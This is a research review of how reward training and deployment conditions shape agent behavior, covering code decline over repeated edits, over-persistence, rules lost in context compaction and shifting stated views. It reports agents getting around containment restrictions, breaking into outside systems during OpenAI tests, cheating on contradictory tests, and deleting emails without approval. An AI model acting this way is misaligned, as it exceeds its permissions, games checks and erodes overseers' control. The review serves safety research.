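| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved (points) | New task solved and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | Same, from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
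| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Passes them, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

In two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's code already failed an earlier test, and these pairs account for about nine-tenths of the 5.6-point drop. Agents almost never repaired the old failures, which is unsurprising because they couldn't see the hidden tests and nobody had asked for repairs. The unrepaired failures explain part of the larger 14.0-point drop, but the old faults also interfered with the new task, which agents solved 7.6 points less often.

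When the agent's code had passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues removed cases where the agent's earlier work had already solved the next task. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. An average disadvantage of more than half a point is therefore unlikely. However, the agent's earlier work had gone well in these tasks, and three small changes may be too few for code debt to build up.

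Most inherited failures seem to have come from earlier tasks left unsolved rather than from side effects of successful work. Agents solved about 43% of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks started from code that didn't yet solve the first. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

One example comes from python_unidiff, a project for reading files that list changes to code. The first task was to add a function that accepts such a list as text. The agent split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to accept text in another part of the program. The agent reused its faulty method and failed again, though it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

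Much of the harm to later work was therefore detectable as soon as the agent finished the earlier task, because a test for the missing line endings already existed. If training used that test, the attempt would score 0 and the behavior would earn no early reward. With a weaker test that did not check line endings, the attempt could score 1, and training would reinforce a fault that hinders later work. In such cases, a more thorough check at the end of a short episode could prevent the harm without making the episode longer. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests for earlier tasks before they declare a new one finished.

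The project parse_crontab comes closer to harm that appears only late. Its first task was to make the program work under Python 3, which lacks some names the old code used. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines the task involved. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the file contained newer code that relied on the developers' definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. However, the developers had written that code for their own version, so a person working on the agent's version might have noticed the missing names.

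### How structure declines over repeated edits

The projects in SWE-Maintain already had a structure that their developers had chosen. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must build on their own designs. It contains 36 programming problems with 196 steps in total. At the first step, the agent writes a program from scratch. Each later step adds requirements, and the agent has to extend its own code without any record of its earlier conversation. The instructions describe only what the program should do, not how to organize it.

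In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add two more languages, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and then three more languages. The agent may have to rewrite much of its first version if it designed the tool around Python alone, but can extend it if it kept the language-specific parts separate.

Orlanski and colleagues measure "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. A function is a named block of code that does one job. Its cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which rises with each decision the code makes. The calculation has two parts:

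- Mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
- Erosion = total mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ total mass of all functions

Suppose a program has ten small functions, each 9 lines long with a complexity of 3. Each has a mass of 3 × √9 = 9, so together they have a mass of 90. The program also has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, which has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Erosion is then 200 ÷ 290, or 0.69, which is close to the average for the agents in the study.

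A separate measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model handled seven similar options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never moved the shared logic into a separate function.

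The researchers made the same measurements in 473 public Python repositories, using up to 30 points in each one's history:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The growth rates are only roughly comparable. A step for an agent is one new set of requirements, while a step for a repository is the gap between two sampled points in its history. Many of the repositories are also established projects, whereas the agents started from nothing. The agents were instructed to satisfy the requirements and told, "That is all you need to do."

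There is some evidence of a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up a lot but only temporarily, while the increases in code complexity and in warnings from code-checking tools persisted. However, the study concerns people's use of a tool, not what training rewarded.

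### Messy code and failed tasks

*SlopCodeBench* reports that agents' code gets steadily worse, while Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage in agent code that passes the earlier tests. Both results can be true because the erosion in *SlopCodeBench* concerns the structure of the code, while SWE-Maintain measures whether the next task succeeds.

Even in Orlanski and colleagues' own data, a program's erosion is only weakly linked to results at the next step. Its correlation with the next step's pass rate was −0.018, practically zero, and its correlation with the next step's cost was 0.167. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of an agent's earlier changes, including their size and complexity. None clearly predicted when an agent building on its own code would fail a task that it could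 solve when building on the developers' code.

Cleaner code did not lead to more success either. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The model could therefore write much tidier code than it did by default. The lower pass rate doesn't show that tidy code is useless, because the instruction may have distracted the model from correctness. The same instruction reduced erosion in two other models, but for most of the models tested, quality still declined from step to step.

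In SlopCodeBench, the share of steps at which agents passed the tests for core features dropped from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a step more than doubled. But the benchmark has no comparison run that starts from clean code, so it can't separate the effect of the agent's earlier choices from that of harder requirements and a larger program. Failures from earlier steps also count against later ones, as in SWE-Maintain. GPT-5.5's success rate rises from 14.8% to 28.1% when the tests from earlier steps are left out.

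A third study, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), challenges the idea that passing the earlier tests is enough. The researchers removed the contents of selected functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests and did not already solve the next task. An agent then attempted that task, starting from either the rewritten code or the human original.

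Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points, and better in three. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). The researchers ran each task only once per condition and some comparisons were small, so individual figures are uncertain. Still, when agents succeeded with only one version of the code, it was the human version 64% of the time.

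Differences in how the rewritten code checked its input and handled errors predicted these failures, but ordinary measures of its complexity and length didn't. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human version would stop with an error. When the rewritten code differed in this way, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. But an AI model acting as judge directly traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a difference, so most remain unexplained.

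Several things could explain the disagreement with SWE-Maintain. Patel and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of their tasks involved much larger changes. The models may also have seen the human code in training, which would make that code easier for them to work with. Kadam notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, one of the four benchmarks in the study, because of this kind of contamination. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their own study may have the same bias, but they found no disadvantage where earlier tests passed.

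If the disadvantage is real, at least part of it starts as a difference that someone could detect early. Giving the function bad input would reveal the missing error immediately, but none of the existing tests did that.

### Before and after reward training

SWE-Maintain, SlopCodeBench and the study by Patel and colleagues all test finished models, so none shows that reward training caused the behavior. A model might have learned to write sprawling functions by training on public code before any reward training began.

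Kadam describes two ways training could make code longer. Models that predict human ratings tend to favor long answers, and GRPO, a common algorithm for training on test results, has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. However, the research behind these findings did not measure code quality.

Some experiments do compare different rewards. *RLPF* (2026), a paper on training models to write fast code, notes that the usual rewards separate correct programs from incorrect ones but don't teach a model to prefer the faster of two correct programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added a reward for speed. Under the usual reward, 13.7% of one model's solutions to programming-contest problems were both correct and as fast as the top 30% of human solutions. With the speed reward added, the share rose to 30.9%, while the share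 of solutions that were correct, regardless of speed, stayed about the same.

Reward can therefore change which working program a model writes. A reward based only on tests gives a tidy program and a messy one the same score if both pass, which is the ignored case from the earlier arithmetic. Training would favor messy code only if it helped an attempt pass, or finish sooner where speed affects the score.

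Training can also discourage damage to existing features. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks. Each attempt's score was the fraction of checks on the requested work that it passed, but on the 1,000 tasks in existing repositories, an attempt scored 0 if it broke any test of existing behavior. On those tasks, an attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks without breaking an existing test scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke an existing test scored 0.

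On DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing projects, the model's success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. The researchers also read its work on selected tasks it could solve only after training. One of these tasks was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded. Before training, the model did this partly by deleting two components it should have kept. After training, it noted what had to stay before making any edits.

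This fits the idea that checking for early damage changes behavior but doesn't establish it, because Mehta and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the penalty for broken tests. Broken features were also a minor cause of the original model's failures, since every old test still passed in 84% of its failed attempts on DeepSWE.

A better-controlled experiment examined the tests that agents write for themselves. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model both for correct repairs and for writing tests that reject incorrect ones. Before this training, the model had learned by imitating recorded attempts, and its tests wrongly accepted 27.0% of a fixed set of bad repairs. Afterward, they accepted 12.6%. Rewarding only correct repairs produced about a third of this improvement. An agent trained only to fix the bug was therefore worse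 at noticing when its fix was wrong, and a fault it misses can pass into the next task.

Neither Mehta and colleagues nor Mohsin and colleagues gave agents further tasks on the resulting code. Researchers could test whether reward training causes problems in later work by running the paired comparison from SWE-Maintain on the same model before and after that training. If it does, the model's code should become a worse starting point for later tasks, relative to the developers' code, even as the model's scores on single tasks rise.

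## Persistence as a rewarded habit

Rewards based on a final test also favor agents that keep trying after something goes wrong. This persistence often makes hard tasks solvable. But when the task can't be done as specified, or every remaining way to finish it would break a rule, the agent should stop or ask, because each further attempt risks doing damage.

### Why continuing pays

Suppose an agent's first fix fails the tests, and each further try has a 10% chance of working. If the agent stops and reports the problem, it scores 0. If it tries up to ten more times, it has a 65% chance of scoring 1, so training reinforces continuing. On a task with no solution, stopping and continuing both score 0, so training never reinforces stopping. The habit the agent learned on solvable tasks can carry over to impossible ones.

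Some rewards penalize slow work but still favor finishing late over stopping early. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover from problems with their tools, each step after the twelfth lowers the score for a finished task by 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.3. An agent that finishes at step 60 therefore scores 0.3, while one that stops after half the required actions scores 0.15. Stopping earns no bonus even when it is the right choice. An agent that makes the same call four or more times scores 0, so the reward does discourage this crude kind of persistence.

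*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead gives a model a fixed reward for ending its reasoning early. If the reward is 0.2 for stopping and 1 for success, continuing has a higher expected reward only when the chance of success is above 20%.

Tests of finished models suggest that knowing when to stop is a separate skill from solving tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of the pairs, and this ability was largely unrelated to how well a model solved tasks. Some agents recognized the problem only after doing something irreversible, such as canceling a flight and then finding no suitable replacement.

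*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a simpler test, which removes a tool that the task requires. Nine models wrongly continued in 23.5% to 73.9% of 1,036 such tasks, according to Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026). One would expect these results if training rewards solving a task more than stopping. But both tests used only finished models, so the results could have another cause.

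### Longer recordings for terminal agents

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (October 2026) examined how training affects persistence in terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a text window. Dang, Just and Jia trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 59,000 recordings of a larger model completing tasks. They trained four versions of the agent, each with a different limit on how much of each recording was used: the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens.

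The researchers call this cut-off the "supervision horizon" and label the versions 4K, 8K, 12K and 16K. With a later cut-off, the agent trains on more of what the larger model did late in a job, often after its first approach had failed. The supervision horizon doesn't limit how long the finished agent can work, and it is not a training horizon, because imitation involves no reward.

Each version made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a standard test for such agents:

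| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Fortran build: successes out of 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Archive password: successes out of 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Web scraper: successes out of 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Text editor: successes out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Text editor: average steps per run | 28.3 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 23.1 |

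The 16K version had 13 more successes than the 8K version. Its clearest gain was in modernizing the build of an old Fortran program, where the build has to fail before the agent can repair it. It also needed fewer steps there on average (12.9 compared with 15.5), so it made better repairs rather than simply trying more often. Only the 12K and 16K versions recovered the archive password, in runs that averaged about 30 steps.

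On the text-editor task, which the 8K version could already solve, the 16K version succeeded less often and worked longer. Dang and colleagues present this as over-persistence but warn that a difference of one or two successes on a single task could be due to chance. Two agents that each succeed half the time would differ by at least two successes in about 45% of such comparisons. The 4K version had the longest runs, so longer recordings did not consistently produce longer runs.

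The web scraper, a program that collects data from web pages, gives better evidence. The 8K version succeeded every time, and the 16K version succeeded five times. When it failed, the 16K version had often written a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then either kept correcting it or introduced an error that broke the program.

From 12K to 16K, the agent gained 18 successes on some tasks and lost 19 on others. Dang and colleagues interpret the 16K results as a single tendency to keep going, which helps when the agent needs to recover and hurts when the work is already done. Longer recordings did not always produce this trade-off overall. Successes rose to 123 when the researchers trained on 8K recordings first and then continued to 16K, although that agent also had more training.

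The study is evidence that one learned tendency can help on some tasks and hurt on others, but it shows neither an early reward nor late-onset harm. The agent learned by imitation, and it broke the web scraper within the same attempt, so a final test would have caught the damage.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model sometimes got around containment restrictions to complete its tasks. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

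OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and gave users more ways to inspect its work. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, though a replay can't reproduce a model's earlier behavior exactly. OpenAI judged the remaining failures low in severity and restored limited access. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

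The case only partly meets the three conditions for a rewarded behavior with late-onset harm. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier, whereas this one often kept trying. Training probably rewarded that persistence, since OpenAI trained the model for long tasks, but the company gives no measurements of how the persistence developed. Greater ability may also explain part of the difference, because getting around a restriction takes skill as well as persistence.

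Some of the missing measurements come from a separate incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that some training tasks could not be solved as intended because tools were missing or not working. Some agents completed their tasks by exceeding the limits set for them, and earned reward for it. This behavior became more frequent during one training run that contributed to the main model behind the incident. That is good evidence of an early reward, although for overstepping limits rather than for persistence alone.

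The same finding counts against treating the harm as late, because agents were already overstepping during training, where a more thorough check could have penalized them. The long-running model's failures might depend more on how long it runs, but OpenAI does not compare the length of those runs with that of its training episodes.

Forgetting, as well as persistence, may have caused some of the new model's failures. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training the new model to remember them helped it behave as intended for longer.

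### Separating the habit from the extra steps

A persistent agent makes more attempts, so it can do more harm in total even if no single attempt is riskier. Bouke separates the number of attempts from the risk of each one by giving each attempt four possible results: the agent finishes, stops safely, oversteps its limits or continues. To tell whether the attempts also become riskier, researchers need to know what happened at each one. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations and found that none reported all the information needed.

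Bouke also reviewed 22 incidents and found that in 13 of them the agent continued instead of stopping. But continuing does not always indicate a strong habit. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a misconfigured command kept it running, and it tried to give up seven more times. Bouke cites an experiment with coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of them, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human.

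The Hugging Face incident shows how strongly overstepping can depend on the task. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through an unauthorized channel. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. But agents probably work longest on the tasks they can't solve, so the ratio could reflect a riskier habit, more attempts, or both.

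Some of the persistence came from a mistake about the scoring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents already had the correct answer but believed that the scoring required more. Many continued for days without improving their scores.

One research team ran two experiments that directly changed how persistent agents were. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they could not complete without breaking a rule. In one task, the only way to bring a set of records under its size limit was to delete some that the law required the organization to keep. The researchers told agents not to stop until the work was done, and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early. Across four models, this raised the share of runs in which the agent broke a rule from 29.2% to 58.3%.

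The same push to continue also helped three of those models on a separate set of hard optimization problems. They produced valid solutions in 78.9% of attempts instead of 60.0%, and made about 2.5 times as many tool calls. When a simulated user asked these models to justify their actions as they worked, the violation rate fell from 68.8% to 41.7%, close to the 38.9% without the added pressure. The models did as well on the optimization problems with this user as with users who asked nothing.

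The team's larger experiment provides better evidence on the role of extra steps. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 97 simulated workplace scenarios where a rule prevented the agent from fully completing its task. When the rule was in an internal document, pressure to finish raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6%. Across all tasks with a rule, the pressure also raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41.

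Several findings suggest that the extra steps were not the whole cause:

- In half of the cases where an agent broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before the software had sent it back to work even once.
- When the software sent agents back with a bare notice instead of an instruction to continue, violations did not differ significantly from the level without pressure in 23 of 24 comparisons.
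- In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool, so ignorance of the rule was rarely the cause.

The instruction to continue therefore seems to have changed which actions agents would take. Still, Lee and colleagues did not compare runs of equal length. The opening instruction could have lengthened a run before its first stop, and an agent that received only a bare notice may have stopped again after a few more steps. Both experiments also used instructions to make agents persist, so they can't show that training rewarded persistence.

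*RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment that did change the reward, using small tasks with rules such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules. Adding a penalty for violations reduced the violation rate to nearly zero. Agents still took about as many actions as before, so the penalty had changed which actions they chose.

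Such a penalty can reduce violations without making an agent overly cautious. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents trained with this kind of penalty did more permitted work than the original model and committed fewer violations. When given broader permission to make outside requests, one of these agents made 17 instead of 9 and committed no violations.

The methods in both papers penalize harm that the training software can detect during the episode. To test for late-onset harm, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a reward for stopping when a task is impossible and one without, and compare their violations at the same step in runs longer than any training episode. OpenAI is already expanding its use of rewards for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so it could make this comparison with its own models.

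## Drift during deployment without a training reward

An agent can behave differently late in a deployment even if training never rewarded the change. If the model's weights stay fixed, a lasting change must come from something in its input, such as a summary, a file or a note. Researchers have studied four main ways this can happen:

| Cause of the change | What goes in | What changes | Where the change persists |
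|---|---|---|---|
| Lost instructions | A summary that replaces the earlier conversation | The agent stops following a rule | Context window |
| Old errors | A mistake in earlier work | Later work builds on the mistake | Files, code and stored results |
| Overextended lessons | Experience from an earlier task | The agent tries fewer approaches | Conversation history and notes |
| Changed tone or views | How a manager or user treats the agent | The opinions the agent expresses | Conversation history and notes |

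The main experiments on these changes tested only models that had already been trained, so they can show that a model fails late in a deployment, and sometimes the immediate cause, but not whether training rewarded the behavior.

### Rules lost in summaries

Software that compacts a long conversation into a summary is usually designed to keep what the agent needs to continue its task. A standing rule may not matter for the next step, so the summary can easily leave it out.

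In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that managed an email inbox. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary. The user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but it deleted emails afterward in 30.

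The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the rule. When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. A reminder may not prevent every deletion because a summary can also misdescribe the task. In one session, the summary described a request for suggestions as a plan to delete promotional and spam emails.

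Wang and colleagues then planted rules in several kinds of long conversations and tested different ways of compacting the conversations. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. A much larger share survived in shorter conversations, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set. Summaries of short and long conversations were about the same length, so they left out more of the long ones.

The loss also affects rules that researchers did not plant. Wang and colleagues examined 126 requirements from people's requests to fix or change software, and no method preserved more than 28.6% of them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) checked 269 requirements from coding sessions and found that the next summary contradicted only 3. Summaries therefore seem much more likely to omit a rule than to reverse it.

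*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how context compaction affects rule-following in seven models across nine tasks. In one task, a company rule forbids sending email to outsiders, and after a long stretch of other work a user asks the agent to email an outside lawyer. With the rules in context, no model broke one. After a single compaction, the models broke them in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. Models that had never received the rules took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so compaction undid much of the rules' effect.

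A long conversation can also make a model less attentive to its instructions, even without compaction. Chen tested this explanation with GLM-5.1. The model followed the rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, broke it in 60% of runs when a summary omitted it, and followed it every time when Chen put it back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar comparison in four areas where failures were easy to produce. Agents overstepped their limits in 87% of runs when compaction removed those limits and in none when it preserved them, so the failures came from the missing rules rather than the shorter text.

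The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it used a DeepSeek model's. Its low rate with its own summaries therefore came largely from writing summaries that retained the rules. Each figure comes from 15 runs, but the difference is large.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organization, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for common safety rules, such as not deleting a company's live database. Models often follow the common rules without being told to, so a test that covers only those rules would miss most of the problem.

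Where the rule appears also matters. In a test of three models, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from a user's message and by 45 points when it came from a stored memory. It had no effect when the rule was in the system message, a set of instructions that the software keeps in place when it summarizes everything else.

Developers can protect other rules in a similar way. Chen's software copied the rule back into the conversation after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to find users' rules and attach them to the summary, and more than 90% of the rules survived.

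Another remedy is to keep the whole conversation where the agent can search it. *You don't need long context* (2026) explains why a summary alone can't be enough for some tasks. If an agent records a long series of coin tosses in a summary with a fixed maximum length, it must eventually lose some results, and summarizing an earlier summary loses even more. A searchable record solves this problem because an agent asked about the 40th toss knows what to look up. Search is less reliable for recovering a forgotten rule, since an agent with no sign that the rule exists may never look for it.

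### Errors kept in files and code

An agent that remembers its instructions may still have made a mistake in its earlier work. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in data analysis, using 68 tasks built from public analyses on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Each task is a series of about 33 questions, with 2,225 in total. The agent answers by writing code in a session that stays open, so it can reuse its variables and intermediate results in later questions.

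The questions often change the analysis or return to an earlier version of it. In one task about Netflix's markets, question 18 changes the cutoff for what counts as a long film, but only for that question. Question 24 is about the current top markets, but uses the scores from question 12, before a later penalty changed them. An agent that makes the temporary cutoff permanent or uses the wrong scores can still get a plausible answer from code that runs without errors.

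Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models, answered 48% of questions correctly on average. Across the models, accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first tenth. Later questions may be harder because they can depend on more earlier results, and accuracy fell as the number of these dependencies grew. The drop may therefore reflect both harder questions and earlier mistakes.

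Xu and colleagues used an AI model to classify a sample of the wrong answers. Between 52% and 69% of each model's errors came from the length of the task rather than from ordinary coding or reasoning mistakes. The most common kind was an answer that would have been correct if an earlier result had been right. Forgetting earlier information was less common. When people classified 200 of the errors without seeing the AI's labels, they agreed with them 81.5% of the time, so these proportions are approximate.

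Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps on late questions than on early ones, a large drop given their overall average of about 3.7 steps per question. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents increasingly relied on their earlier code and checked less, which would let old errors spread. That is plausible, but an agent also needs to explore the data less once it knows what the files contain. More steps did not guarantee better answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 170 steps per task and GPT-5.4 about 69, yet GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher.

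To test the effect of stored results more directly, Xu and colleagues reset GPT-5.4's coding session once in each of 63 tasks, after 2 to 15 questions. The reset deleted the variables and intermediate results but left the conversation intact, so the agent could rebuild what it needed. They then compared the agent's accuracy on the remaining questions with its accuracy in a run without a reset.

The reset helped slightly when the agent had answered no more than about 70% of the remaining questions correctly without it, and hurt substantially when the agent had done better than that. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset can clear out accumulated errors, but that it also discards useful work.

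Chance may explain part of this pattern. The researchers grouped the tasks by the agent's score on the same questions later used for the comparison. Even if the reset had no effect, a run that scored badly partly through bad luck would tend to improve on a second attempt, and a lucky run would tend to get worse. Grouping the tasks by a separate run would have avoided this problem. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a reset can destroy useful work than that it repairs bad work.

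### Lessons applied too widely

An agent can also carry over a lesson that was correct for one task but doesn't suit the next. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether experience affects agents that build machine-learning models. They gave five agents groups of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task. In one condition, an agent kept its conversation and files between tasks, and in the other it started every task fresh.

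Experience helped mainly at the beginning. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents' best solutions were on average 24 points better on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Experience raised the average score of Claude Sonnet 4.6's submitted solutions by 7.6 points, while the other four agents' averages changed by less than a point in either direction.

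Some individual failures are not visible in these averages. In one task, Claude Opus 5 began a large experiment before it had saved any solution, and it ran out of time with nothing to submit. It then wrote itself a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes, before making any improvements. On a later task it followed the rule, trained a small model on part of the data and produced only two valid solutions, while a fresh copy of Opus 5 produced eight. The experienced agent's final solution scored 0.978 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the fresh copy's scored 0.998.

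The rule prevented another missing submission but made the agent explore less. In that respect it resembles a habit that is rewarded in training and causes harm later. But the agent learned the rule during deployment rather than in training, so a fresh session without the old notes would not have it.

In a second case, the notes closely matched the new task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 21 notes from earlier forecasting work, one of which named a particular type of model as the best known. It had a working solution after 9 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for a copy that received notes about unrelated tasks. But it stayed with the recommended type of model, and its forecast error was 0.588, compared with 0.543 for the other copy and 0.538 for an agent with no notes.

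Notes do not always have this effect. In a solar-power forecasting task, an agent's notes suggested a daily cycle of 96 readings. The agent checked the new data, found a cycle of about 288 readings, and corrected the number while keeping the general method. Its final error was lower than that of an agent with unrelated notes.

Qin and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how agents use experience, so the cases don't show how often lessons do harm. They also ran most comparisons only once. The overall results suggest that keeping experience often helps when time is short, but the individual cases suggest that agents should check whether an old lesson still applies.

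### Changes in tone and stated views

Working conditions can influence what an agent writes about its work. In Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, each agent learned that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarize a technical document. The researchers varied four conditions independently:

- **Work:** A manager either accepted the summary quickly or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without a useful explanation.
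- **Pay:** The four workers received equal or unequal credits, and the reason for unequal pay also varied.
- **Manager:** The manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** Half the agents learned that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

The experiment included 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, followed by 320 more to investigate the cause. Afterward, the agents answered a survey about their views. Agents that had done the repetitive work were sometimes more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in.

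*Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes the researchers as saying that some differences did not appear in the other two models. They also found no big differences based on how the manager treated the agents or how much the agents earned. The repetitive work seems to have mattered more. When the researchers asked the agents to write tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most typical of agents that had done repetitive work.

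These views would normally disappear when the conversation ended, but the researchers also asked agents to write notes for future workers, and some of the notes expressed the same views. One by Gemini 3 Pro contained a warning about arbitrary rules and an instruction to "remember the feeling of having no voice." A note like this could affect a later session if the software gives it to another agent.

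Hall and Nguyen suggest that models trained on large amounts of human writing may act out the views people express about similar work. The change would then be a response to the conversation, much like adopting a role. They do not claim that the agents are conscious. A change in stated opinion also need not affect how well an agent works or whether it follows instructions. The same note from Gemini advised the next worker to simply do the task as given.

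### Evidence from longer runs

Several studies that seem to measure long-term drift provide weaker evidence than their headline figures suggest. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses 847 simulated workflows, rather than measurements of agents in use, to project a 42% fall in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%, for groups of agents that work together. The figure compares workflows that had become unstable with ones that had stayed stable, so it isn't the average decline over time, even within the simulation. The study is useful mainly for its suggestions about what to monitor, such as changes in which tools an agent uses.

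*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses real models but defines drift differently, as any action that exceeds the agent's permissions and that no attacker prompted. An agent can therefore drift on its first action. Each of the paper's 648 tasks offers an acceptable way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's permissions. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email has the contact record it needs, but it can also search a manager's mailbox for more background.

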